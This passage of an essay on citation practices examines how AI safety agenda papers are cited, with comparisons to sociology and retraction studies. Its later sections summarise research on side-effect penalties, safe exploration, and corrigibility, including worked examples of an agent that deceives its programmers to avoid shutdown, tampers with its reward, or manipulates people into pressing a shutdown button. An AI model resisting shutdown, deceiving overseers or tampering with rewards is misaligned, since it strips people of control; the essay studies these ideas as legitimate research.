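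Sieweke (2014), in *Pierre Bourdieu in management and organization studies*, found the opposite trend in citations of Bourdieu, a French sociologist. He read 352 articles that cited Bourdieu in nine management journals up to 2012 and sorted them by depth of engagement. Limited articles briefly mention one of Bourdieu's concepts without explaining it, intermediate ones discuss his work or build a measure around a concept, and comprehensive ones engage with him at length. Most citations in the 1980s and early 1990s were limited, and the share of deeper ones grew after 2000.

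Nearly half of the concepts that authors cited were capital (resources such as money, education and social contacts), habitus (the dispositions people acquire from their social surroundings) and field (a network of positions in which people compete for resources). The depth differed between them:

| Concept | Limited | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 62.0% | 27.1% | 10.9% |
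| Habitus | 50.0% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| Field | 50.0% | 29.7% | 20.3% |

Sieweke suggests that authors engaged more with Bourdieu's concept of "field" because organisation scholars already had a similar concept, which Bourdieu had partly inspired. A single figure for Bourdieu would hide such differences between his concepts, and a single figure for *Concrete Problems* might hide differences between its five problems.

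The trend also differs between fields. Sieweke reports that Sallaz and Zavisca, who developed the three levels of depth, found growing numbers of citations to Bourdieu in American sociology between 1980 and 2004, but a falling share of deeper ones. So the same books were getting more serious use in one field and less in a neighbouring one during roughly the same years. Sieweke's percentages are somewhat uncertain, because he coded the articles himself and discussed only doubtful cases with a colleague. He recoded everything six weeks later and gave 90.9% of the articles the same depth, which shows that he was consistent, but another reader might have coded the articles differently.

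Authors can also rely on a concept without examining it closely. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, analysed 289 papers from 14 journals about absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argue that researchers had come to take the concept for granted, without stating the assumptions behind it, and that this had stifled research. Many such citations could still be substantive. A paper that measures the absorptive capacity of 200 firms would have no subject without the concept, even if its authors gave the definition little thought.

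Teplitskiy and colleagues mention two more classics with a similar history. Mizruchi and Fein (1999) studied citations to DiMaggio and Powell's article on why organisations come to resemble one another, and found that authors used it in ways only loosely connected to its contents. Susan Leigh Star complained in 2010 that people who cited her paper on "boundary objects" tended to miss key features of the concept. She is not a neutral judge of how others use her work, though she presumably knows what she meant by the term.

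### A suspected precursor

In *How Talcott Parsons Failed His ASQ Audition*, Aldrich asked whether an early text that sounds like later research actually contributed to it. The same question applies to the agenda papers. Parsons was a leading American sociologist when ASQ began publication in 1956, and he wrote two of the 11 articles in its first two issues. In them he described an organisation as a system whose values define its goal and make it legitimate in the wider society. About two decades later, neoinstitutional theorists argued that organisations often adopt structures to look legitimate to outsiders. Parsons and these theorists both used the words "institutional" and "legitimacy", and Aldrich initially thought that Parsons might be an overlooked pioneer of the theory.

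He searched the journal from 1956 to 2024 and took notes on the text around each citation. Of the 1,772 articles it had published, 128 cited something by Parsons and 35 cited the two articles from 1956. Only four authors did so in the first decade.

Aldrich found five common uses of Parsons. Some authors cited him for the general idea that organisations pursue goals. Levine and White, for instance, quoted his definition in 1961 and did not mention him again. Others cited him as an example of thinking about social systems, or for the point that an organisation's context matters. In 1997 Geletkanycz and Hambrick cited him as one of two references for the statement that legitimacy is an important resource. Such citations are ceremonial, because plenty of other works could have supported statements this general.

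The remaining use is less clear. Parsons distinguished technical, managerial and institutional levels of responsibility in an organisation, and authors often cited this distinction to argue that it did not go far enough. Disputing a specific distinction can be a substantive use, even in a single sentence. Aldrich does not say how many citations were of each kind, so a coder who applied the two tests for agenda papers might find a few more substantive citations than he did.

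Paul Hirsch's 1975 citation of Parsons is weaker evidence of a precursor to neoinstitutional theory than it first appears. Hirsch credited Parsons with the concept of "institutional environments" two years before Meyer and Rowan published one of the theory's founding papers. However, Parsons had not used that phrase. He wrote of "institutional patterns" and "institutional structures", and used the word "environment" only three times in the two articles. Hirsch credited him in the paper's second sentence and then ignored him for the rest of it.

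Only Stern and Barley discussed Parsons at length, and they did so in 1996, when neoinstitutional theory was already well established and they could see which of his remarks resembled it. Their article is good evidence of how people read Parsons in 1996, but it can't show that anyone used his ideas to build the theory in the 1970s.

The resemblance was also partly superficial. Parsons assumed that organisations faithfully reflect the values of their society and that their structure serves efficiency. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt a structure to signal their reliability to customers and suppliers, whether or not it helps them coordinate their work. Aldrich would have missed this disagreement if he had only searched for shared vocabulary.

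Aldrich blames the neglect on Parsons's abstract theorising, which gave researchers little to investigate, and on his lack of interest in other people's work. The two articles cite only seven works by others, and they ignore Philip Selznick, whose studies of how organisations struggle with their surroundings were highly relevant. Parsons's general approach also went out of fashion in the 1960s. If Aldrich is right, *Research Priorities* and *Concrete Problems* had better prospects, because both draw heavily on other people's research.

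Aldrich's conclusion concerns two articles in one journal, and does not show that Parsons had no influence on organisation studies. Over the same period, 101 articles in ASQ cited his other works, including a 1960 book that explains the three levels more fully and became the usual reference for them. A student could also have learned his ideas in a lecture and never cited him. Many people will likewise have first heard of the problems the agenda papers describe in a talk or from a colleague.

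### Citations to retracted papers

Woo and Walsh, in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, used citations of retracted papers as an indirect measure of how closely authors attend to what they cite. A retracted paper is one the journal has withdrawn after publication, usually because of a serious flaw. Anyone who depends on the paper has good reason to care about its retraction, so authors who keep citing it without acknowledging the retraction perhaps did not need it.

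The study covers 2,123 retracted papers and more than 100,000 citations to them. About 38% of the citations came after the retraction, or 44% if each retracted paper counts equally. Woo and Walsh also examined 4,777 later citing passages and found that only 83 (1.74%) contained the word "retraction" or a variant of it.

Citations made after a retraction came somewhat more often from fields far from that of the retracted paper, especially when it had appeared in a prestigious journal. Woo and Walsh measured distance by comparing the titles and abstracts of the citing and retracted papers. One standard deviation of extra distance raised the chance that a citation came after the retraction by about 0.8 percentage points for papers in ordinary journals and 1.9 points for those in prestigious ones. These effects are small next to 38%, but they fit the explanation that authors citing work outside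 their own field rely on cues such as a journal's reputation and read less carefully.

Citations made after a retraction were also more likely to appear in a string of references. About 59% of citations stood alone before a retraction, compared with 52% afterwards. Woo and Walsh treat citation in a string as a sign of weaker engagement, which fits the example from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

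However, someone who cites a paper without mentioning its retraction may still have needed the work. They may have read it closely and built on it without hearing about the retraction, particularly since many journals and databases fail to display the notice. Woo and Walsh randomly sampled 20 passages citing papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier for severe reasons, such as fabricated data. None mentioned the retraction, and most seemed to use the paper as a foundation for an argument. Those authors were careless, but some of their citations were probably substantive, because the argument would have been weaker without the false result.

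It is unclear how many authors read the papers they cite. Woo and Walsh mention a 1987 survey suggesting that authors had thoroughly read about 75% of their references. They also mention an estimate, based on how misprints spread between reference lists, that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other papers. Both figures are unlikely to be right for the same population unless many authors copy references to papers they have already read.

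### Why the survey and the case studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that famous papers have more influence per citation than obscure ones, but the case studies include no obscure papers. Aldrich did not code the citations to the other nine articles in the first two issues of ASQ, so he can't tell whether Parsons received a larger share of ceremonial citations than they did. If citations to all of them were mostly ceremonial, his result would reflect the journal's habits more than anything particular to Parsons.

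Chance is unlikely to explain the result on Parsons. A random sample of 35 references from the survey would be expected to include about six with a major influence, and the probability of finding one or none is about 1%. But this calculation treats major influence and extended discussion as the same thing, which they are not.

The survey measured influence that authors reported, while Aldrich and Sieweke looked for use that a reader can see. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that outside coders tend to miss influence that doesn't show in the text, and so overestimate how many citations are "rhetorical", meaning that the cited work had little influence. But the survey's respondents were answering in 2018 about work published in 2015, and they may have misremembered its origins or described them too neatly. People who had just seen a paper's citation count did not report noticeably different influence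 from people who had not, so respondents were probably not exaggerating the influence of famous papers to look well read.

How the works were chosen probably affects the findings too. Teplitskiy and colleagues drew papers at random within each level of citation, whereas scholars who study how people cite a particular classic often choose it because they suspect that people neglect or misunderstand it. Aldrich was surprised by how rarely authors cited Parsons, and Star was defending her own concept. Works that people use routinely and correctly attract fewer articles about how people cite them.

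The type of work probably explains much of the rest. Many of the most-cited papers in the laboratory sciences describe a method. Researchers who follow the method can truthfully report a major influence, because the survey gives choice of method as an example. Weber, Bourdieu and Parsons mainly offered concepts, which are easy to mention without using. The survey's model does not separate methods papers from conceptual ones, so influence may rise with citation count partly because methods papers make up a larger share of the most-cited work. If so, a conceptual paper with 10,000 citations would have less influence per citation than the model predicts.

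### Which comparison fits an agenda paper

An agenda paper is closer to Bourdieu's work than to a laboratory method, because it mainly supplies concepts and problems. *Corrigibility* is a partial exception because it includes a formal model. Sieweke's figures are therefore the most useful of these comparisons for a study that codes citing passages. Half or more of the articles that cited each of Bourdieu's main concepts did so briefly, and between 11% and 20% engaged with it at length. A brief citation is not always ceremonial, since it can still adopt a specific definition. Still, if 60% of the citations to *Concrete Problems* were ceremonial, this would not look unusual for a well-known conceptual work.

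Researchers who ask authors directly should find the survey the better comparison. They could put the same question to people who have cited the agenda papers and see whether more than 17.6% report a major influence, or more than the model predicts for papers with similar citation counts. A coded share of 9% would not show that an agenda paper has half the usual influence, because it measures something different from the survey's 17.6%.

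Aldrich's study is the best model for checking whether an agenda paper was a precursor, since he recorded what later authors used and when. A 2017 citation that adopts an agenda paper's problem definition is more useful here than a generous historical paragraph from 2025. His method also suggests checking whether the agenda paper contains what later authors credit it with, as Hirsch's citation shows.

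The retraction study is the least suitable comparison, because journals have little reason to retract a list of open problems. But it does suggest coding citations from distant fields separately. Authors in law or medicine who need a reference on AI safety may well cite a famous paper without reading it closely, and many such citations could lower the substantive share even if AI safety researchers used the paper as much as ever.

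Future coders could also include a comparison in their study, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did by asking each respondent about two references. For every paper that cites an agenda, they could code the agenda citation and a randomly chosen reference of about the same age from the same list. Both citations would then have the same authors and the same coders. If 9% of the agenda citations were substantive but 30% of the others were, citing papers would be making unusually light use of the agenda. If both figures were 9%, they would be treating it much like their other references.

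## Citations that use a problem definition or a method

This section examines citing papers on side effects, safe exploration and shutdown, because an agenda paper is most likely to have supplied a definition on those topics. Random sampling would be the right way to estimate how often authors rely on an agenda paper, but it is a slow way to find good examples. Because the papers here were chosen as strong candidates, the share that pass the two tests is no guide to citing papers in general, and several fail despite that selection.

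### Side effects

Negative side effects are harmful disruptions that an agent causes to its environment while doing its task. Amodei and colleagues introduce the problem with a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designers could penalise breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else in the room that the robot might damage. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so the agent may disrupt them for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

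Amodei and colleagues suggest several ways to limit side effects besides comparing the outcome with the starting state or with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. An agent could learn a penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing. It could be uncertain about its reward and assume that a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Designers could also penalise an agent for having too much influence. One measure of influence is empowerment, which is roughly how much information the agent's choice of actions carries about the future. They say this measure would not work as it stands, because a button that cuts power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

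"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes an experiment in which researchers would give an agent a simple goal in a toy world full of vases, change the layout in every episode, and see whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes close use of this material. It presents small test environments for eight safety problems, on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In the side-effects environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. A box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. A performance score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall.

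Leike and colleagues credit Amodei and colleagues with the problem of side effects, repeat their example of the box and the vase, and discuss three of the remedies. They object that comparing the outcome with inaction goes wrong when inaction would lead to something bad, because the agent may then avoid its task, or complete it and undo the result. The citation is clearly substantive, because much of the discussion assesses remedies that a general paper on AI risk would not supply. Leike and colleagues also add a way to measure success and shift the definition slightly. They are especially concerned with effects that are hard to reverse, while the 2016 definition covers any harmful disruption.

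*AI Safety Gridworlds* cites a 2014 survey by Pecka and Svoboda for safe exploration and a 2009 work for distributional shift. This is unsurprising, since *Concrete Problems* mainly reviews older research on those two problems.

### A penalty worked through

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the idea of an impact penalty into a formula and tested several versions. At every step the agent receives

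total reward = *r* − β · *d*(*x*; *b*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *x* is the current state of the world, and *b* is a baseline state for comparison, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function *d* measures how much worse *x* is than *b*, and β sets how heavily this counts. Their own measure, relative reachability, is

*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0)

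The sum runs over all *N* possible states *s*. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*; *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* in any number of steps, and 0 if it can't. If every state was reachable before the agent acted, *d* is the share of states that its action made unreachable.

Take the box environment again, with invented numbers. The robot and the box can be in ten different arrangements, all reachable at the start. Pushing the box to the right leaves eight of them reachable, and pushing it into the corner leaves only three. The short route takes five steps and the long one seven. If the agent pays the penalty once, for the push, the totals are:

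| Route | Task reward | *d* | Total if β = 2 | Total if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, box into the corner | 45 | 0.7 | 43.6 | 38 |
| Long, box to the right | 43 | 0.2 | 42.6 | 41 |

With a light penalty the agent still traps the box, and with any β above 4 it takes the longer route.

*Concrete Problems* already contains two parts of this calculation: subtracting a penalty for change and comparing the result with what a passive robot would have brought about. The measure of change is new, since Amodei and colleagues wrote only of a distance between states and warned that the results would depend on its definition. If the distance is the number of cells the box has moved, both pushes incur the same penalty and the agent takes the short route whatever the value of β.

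Surprisingly, the citation itself is ceremonial. Krakovna and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* once, in their opening sentence, for the statement that avoiding unnecessary side effects is an important part of safe behaviour. They also cite the agenda by Taylor and colleagues there, which would support the statement just as well. They credit the comparison with inaction to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Levinstein, and the comparison with the starting state to research on safe exploration. A coder who reads only the citing passage would not learn how much of the formula's structure *Concrete Problems* had already described.

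The experiments also support the 2016 warning that an agent penalised for departures from the starting state would resist changes made by others. Krakovna and colleagues built a test environment modelled on a small sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline and relative reachability as its measure, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop anyone eating it. They do not cite the 2016 warning.

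Using inaction as the baseline caused a different fault. In one environment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. It rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, much as Leike and colleagues had feared. The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, a baseline that Krakovna and colleagues credit to the next paper in this line of work.

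### From cited problem to common property

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalise an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals, which can be random. They reason that spilled paint or a broken vase gets in the way of many different goals, probably including whatever the designers really wanted. In the box environment, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping the box.

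The citation by Turner and colleagues passes both tests. They quote the 2016 statement of the problem, add that a badly specified reward will have more serious consequences as agents take on more real tasks, and say they will focus on "mitigating these consequences". Without the quotation, the paper would not state what it is trying to prevent.

*Conservative Agency* also rejects the proposal to penalise empowerment, because the measure depends too much on how one encodes the agent's actions. The objection is sound, but it is close to the one Amodei and colleagues had already made with their power button example. *Conservative Agency* does not mention that they had doubts about the proposal, though Leike and colleagues do.

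The later methods also depart from the 2016 idea of limiting influence. Amodei and colleagues wanted to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Relative reachability, in the form used above, penalises an agent for losing options but not for gaining them, while Turner and colleagues penalise both.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) came closest to carrying out the experiment proposed in 2016. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A program generates the levels, and the agent earns points for building some patterns and removing others. Nearby green patterns do not affect the agent's reward, but the testers measure how much the agent damages them. The setup is very similar to the room full of vases with a new layout in every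 episode.

Wainwright and Eckersley cite *Concrete Problems* only ceremonially, as one of three surveys of safety problems and as a reference for distributional shift. They take the structure of their damage measure, a baseline and a distance from it, from Krakovna and colleagues. Their use of random levels with something fragile in the background may come from the proposal in *Concrete Problems*, or perhaps anyone who wanted to test for side effects would have thought of it.

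A year later, one paper in this line of work no longer had *Concrete Problems* among its 24 references, although its problem is recognisably the one from 2016. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method from *Conservative Agency* to SafeLife, this time with a single auxiliary goal that a program generated without any information about what to protect. On a task where new cells appear at random, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary learner's reward and caused 39% of that learner's side effects.

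Later papers have since drawn directly on *Conservative Agency* and its successors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes the same penalty from Turner and colleagues and adjusts its weight while the agent operates, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Researchers who join such a line of work late will naturally cite the method they are improving, so substantive citations of the agenda paper can become rarer while research on its problem continues.

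### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict. Amodei and colleagues define safe exploration as ensuring that these actions have no bad or irreversible consequences that "outweigh the long-term value of exploration". In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The approaches they describe include learning from human demonstrations, practising in simulation, and exploring only where the agent can recover from the worst mistake.

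One of the authors, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject three years later in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, written with Ray and Achiam. The paper presented Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks released on 21 November 2019, according to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). The robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The 18 main environments cover three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty.

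Ray and colleagues recommend treating safe exploration as a problem with constraints:

maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), *J*ᵣ is its expected reward, *J*꜀ is the expected cost of its unsafe actions, and *d* is a limit that people set. This framework comes from the mathematician Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained decision processes.

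The usual alternative to constraints is to subtract a penalty for each unsafe action. Suppose a risky policy earns 100 points with five collisions, and a careful one earns 60 with one collision. An agent that maximises its total will choose the careful policy only if the penalty is more than 10 points per collision, and the designers can't know that figure before training. With constraints, they allow at most two collisions, which rules out the risky policy.

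Ray and colleagues define the problem differently from *Concrete Problems*. The 2016 definition weighs harm against the value of what the agent learns. Ray and colleagues keep safety and performance separate, and they want agents to respect the safety limit throughout training. *Concrete Problems* mentions methods with separate safety and performance functions, but only in one sentence that cites earlier work.

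Ray and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* three times before they describe their experiments. The first citation is in a string of five references for the problem itself, and the second is as one of two overviews of AI safety. The third supports their remark that robustness to distributional shift is a key issue, which is why they randomise the layouts. Other works could replace it in all three places, but Altman's framework is indispensable because it determines what the environments measure and which algorithms are compared.

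Their results show why the definition matters. They scaled the scores so that an ordinary learning algorithm had a reward of 1 and a constraint violation of 1. A version that adjusted its penalty during training reduced the violation to 0.026, but its reward fell to 0.24. A method designed for constrained problems had a reward of 0.784 but a violation of 0.593. If safety and performance were combined into a single score, the ranking of these methods would depend on how the two were weighted.

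The two papers are probably more closely connected than the ceremonial citations suggest. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a suite of toy environments for safe exploration, and warned that agents might overfit to particular dangers. Safety Gym is such a suite, with random layouts to prevent memorisation, and Amodei, who co-wrote both papers, would have known of the suggestion whether or not Safety Gym cited it. Safety Gym also uses vases as fragile objects. Vases appear repeatedly in this literature, which is suggestive but not proof of a connection, since a vase is an obvious thing for a robot to break.

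### A dispute over the vocabulary

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe apply the vocabulary of the 2016 paper to real incidents and find it too narrow. They want an account of failure that also includes the social setting in which people use a system.

The paper easily passes both tests. It is about how well one particular vocabulary describes actual failures, so citing a different work on AI safety would not serve the same purpose.

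### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Corrigibility requires at least four things. The system must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

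They then study shutdown as a simpler case and list five conditions for the agent's utility function:

1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It must not give the agent an incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. It must give the agent an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
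5. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

Utility indifference is their main idea for meeting the second and third conditions together. As with the fixed amount *c* in their small model, the agent gets just enough utility for shutting down that it doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. Suppose it expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance someone will press the button. On average it gets 7. Deceiving the programmers could cut that chance to 10% but would lose the agent one unit if it keeps running. It would then get 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it does better by deceiving them. If shutting down is also worth 10, it gets 10 by being honest and 9.1 by deceiving them. However, an agent that doesn't care about the button also has no particular reason to keep it working.

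The idea of indifference is older than *Corrigibility*. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaved. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives or the person, unless it was somehow indifferent to the explosion. Armstrong later co-wrote *Corrigibility*, so an author who needs a reference only for indifference has at least two papers to choose from. It is harder to find a substitute for *Corrigibility* when citing the five conditions as a set.

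*Conservative Agency* contains a borderline case. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability partly because an agent that avoids shutdown gains the ability to pursue its goals. They write that an agent should accept shutdown without wanting to shut itself down, and cite *Corrigibility* together with *The Off-Switch Game*. Their design depends on this requirement, but either reference alone would probably support it. The citation is therefore ceremonial under the two tests, though that seems a little harsh.

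*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) takes a different approach to shutdown, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 6 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 1.6 on average. If the human can tell which case applies and stops only the bad plan, waiting is worth 3.6 on average. So the robot has a reason not to disable the switch, as long as it wants what the human wants and is unsure what that is.

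Soares and colleagues had considered this kind of uncertainty and doubted that it would be enough. In their example, an agent's goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by expressing their displeasure. The agent would want to find out which drugs please people most, but would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. *The Off-Switch Game* addresses the same shutdown problem as *Corrigibility* but does not use indifference to solve it. The resemblance between the models would not by itself show that one relied on the other.

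Later papers studied the off-switch game itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. The research grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI supported, so MIRI may have influenced the paper through the workshop, although the game came from researchers elsewhere. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who cannot observe everything.

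### Proofs about the 2015 conditions

Two papers from 2025 are among the clearest cases of substantive use, because their main claims refer to the five conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a way to modify any goal so that it meets the first three conditions and the last, with an extension for the fourth. The paper contrasts this with *The Off-Switch Game*, whose result requires an agent already trying to satisfy human preferences. Without the 2015 conditions, *Corrigibility Transformation* would need another standard for judging whether its method works.

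*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an impossibility result and presents it as a generalisation of the results on shutdown resistance in *Corrigibility*. The result concerns agents that maximise the sum of a single reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The agent can shut down, after which it receives nothing, or tamper with its reward, after which it receives more than twice the normal maximum at every step. For example, if the normal maximum is 1 and each step counts for 10% less than the one before, an agent that leaves its reward alone can get at most 10 in total, while one that raises its reward to 2.1 gets about 19 from the next step onwards. The theorem states that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every environment that contains these options.

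The two results may well be compatible, since the impossibility result covers one kind of agent in environments where it can tamper with its reward, and *Corrigibility Transformation* changes the goal itself. Both papers adopt the same five conditions; otherwise, readers could not ask whether the results conflict. Both citations clearly pass the tests.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the definition in *Corrigibility*. The author sets aside deception and the repair and preservation of safety measures, and starts from a simpler version by Elliott Thornley, whose theorems build on those in *Corrigibility*. In that version, an agent shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, and does not try to prevent or cause the press. The author replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the requirement to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing a request,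 since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. The citation to *Corrigibility* is substantive, though narrowly so, because the author took the definition partly from Thornley.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) disputes the third condition outright. It proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, or even deliberately cause harm to make them press it. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks, and devotes a section to comparing the two approaches. Because the objection is the main challenge the paper tries to answer, the citation is as substantive as those in the two papers with proofs.

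### The two broader MIRI agendas

None of the citing papers above takes a problem directly from *Agent Foundations*. One paper from outside MIRI, by Krakovna and colleagues, cites *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and works on impact measures, one of its eight topics. But the citation is the ceremonial one in their opening sentence, where citing *Concrete Problems* would have been enough.

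Counts of zero and one are weak evidence of neglect, since most of these papers are about problems from *Concrete Problems* and *Corrigibility*. Mathematicians who study logical uncertainty, for instance, would publish elsewhere and could easily cite a more specialised report instead.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* shows how an outside paper can discuss a problem similar to one in *Agent Foundations* without relying on the agenda. Leike and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually treats an agent as separate from its environment. Soares and Fallenstein describe much the same gap in their problem of naturalized induction, but Leike and colleagues cite other work on it, including a 2012 paper by Orseau and Ring. They cite *Agent Foundations* only in their introduction, in a list with three other agendas.

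Outside researchers have used more specific work from MIRI. Krakovna and colleagues discuss quantilization, an approach to mild optimization (another of the eight topics) in which an agent picks from among its best actions instead of always taking the very best one. They credit it to a separate 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. Similarly, *Corrigibility* is a supporting paper for *Agent Foundations*, and all the proofs about its five conditions count as uses of *Corrigibility* alone. Counting only the agendas' own citations would miss this work. Adding the citations of every supporting paper would credit the agendas with too much, because an author can use the shutdown conditions without having read, or agreed with, the agenda they were meant to support.

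## Citations that keep the name and change the problem

People who write about "reward hacking" or "scalable oversight" usually cite a paper for the term, and authors may keep citing it for years while the term's meaning changes. In 1978 the information scientist Henry Small studied highly cited chemistry papers and found that different authors mostly cited a given paper for the same thing. According to *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (Bornmann, Wray and Haunschild, 2019), he concluded that such papers, which he called concept symbols, serve as "standard symbols" for particular ideas, methods and data.

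Small and Greenlee (1980), in *Citation Context Analysis of a Co-citation Cluster*, measured how uniform this use can be. They took 47 papers related to recombinant DNA, each with at least 16 citations in 1976, read passages citing them, and summarized what each paper was cited for in a short phrase. The share of passages matching the phrase was 87% for a 1972 paper cited for "transformation" (getting bacteria to take up DNA) and 33% for a 1974 paper cited for "frog DNA cloning". The average over all 47 papers was about 76%.

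The association between a term and a paper probably forms gradually. The first people to cite the paper have to describe what is in it. Later authors can assume that readers know, so they shorten the description to the term and a reference. Newcomers can then learn to cite the paper for that term from other people's introductions, without ever reading it.

Such a citation gives credit for the term and narrows down what the author means by it, but it does not show that the author used the cited work. Bornmann and colleagues give the example of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which someone might cite because they need his concept of a paradigm or because they hope to please a reviewer who admires the book.

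Bornmann and colleagues also count how often the names of a book's concepts appear in the sentences that cite it. "Paradigm" accounts for over 80% of the concept-related citations to Kuhn. The same search on citations to *Concrete Problems* would show which of its five problems people cite it for, but it would count every mention of "scalable oversight" the same way, whatever the citing author meant by it.

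The problems in the agenda papers are also easier to redefine than many of the things in the DNA study. One of those 47 papers stood for pSC101, a particular ring of bacterial DNA, and two laboratories that work with pSC101 are using the same molecule. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" states the problem of scalable oversight in a few sentences, and the next author can state it differently.

### Extending a problem or borrowing its name

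When a paper cites an agenda paper but defines the problem differently, it may be extending the original problem to systems that did not exist when the agenda paper came out, in which case the citation is fair credit. Or it may address a different problem and cite the agenda paper only as the source of the term.

The citing text usually contains some evidence of whether it extends the problem or keeps only the name. Authors who extend a problem often say what they have added. The agenda paper's examples should still count as examples under the new definition, and its suggested remedies should still make sense, even if better ones now exist. A name-only citation is more likely if the definition changes without comment, the old examples no longer qualify and the method comes from elsewhere. The citation is also name-only if a reader who looked up the reference to learn what the term means would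 come away with the wrong problem.

### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues use this term for cases in which the designers know the right objective, or at least have a way to evaluate it, but can't practically evaluate it often. Their example is again a robot that cleans an office. The designers want to know how happy the user would be after closely inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learned only from that signal might sweep dirt under the rug.

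The main proposal for scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time but has to do well all of the time. The agent can use the rewards it sees to learn which easily observed signals to trust. As a first experiment, the paper suggests a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes. This would test whether the agent can learn nearly as quickly as it would with the reward always visible.

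Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) cite *Concrete Problems* once, in the first sentence of the introduction to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The citation supports their definition of scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, in a way that keeps working "past the point that models start to achieve broadly human-level performance". Amodei and colleagues do not mention human-level performance when they define the problem, and their worry was that overseers have too little time. Bowman and colleagues use the same term for the problem of overseers who know too little.

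The best argument for treating the new definition as an extension is that the second problem is an extreme case of the first. Oversight is slow if checking a piece of work takes three hours, and so slow that nobody will do it if the checker would first need ten years of study. This argument works for the general idea of making scarce human judgement go further, but it fails for the 2016 methods, because they need at least a few correct evaluations to learn from. An agent that sees its true reward in 10% of episodes can discover that hiding dirt doesn't increase that reward. If that share falls to zero, the agent has nothing against which to check the more easily obtained signals.

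The experimental design in the 2022 paper is meant to imitate the case with no correct evaluations. It comes from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts, who judge the results only at the end.

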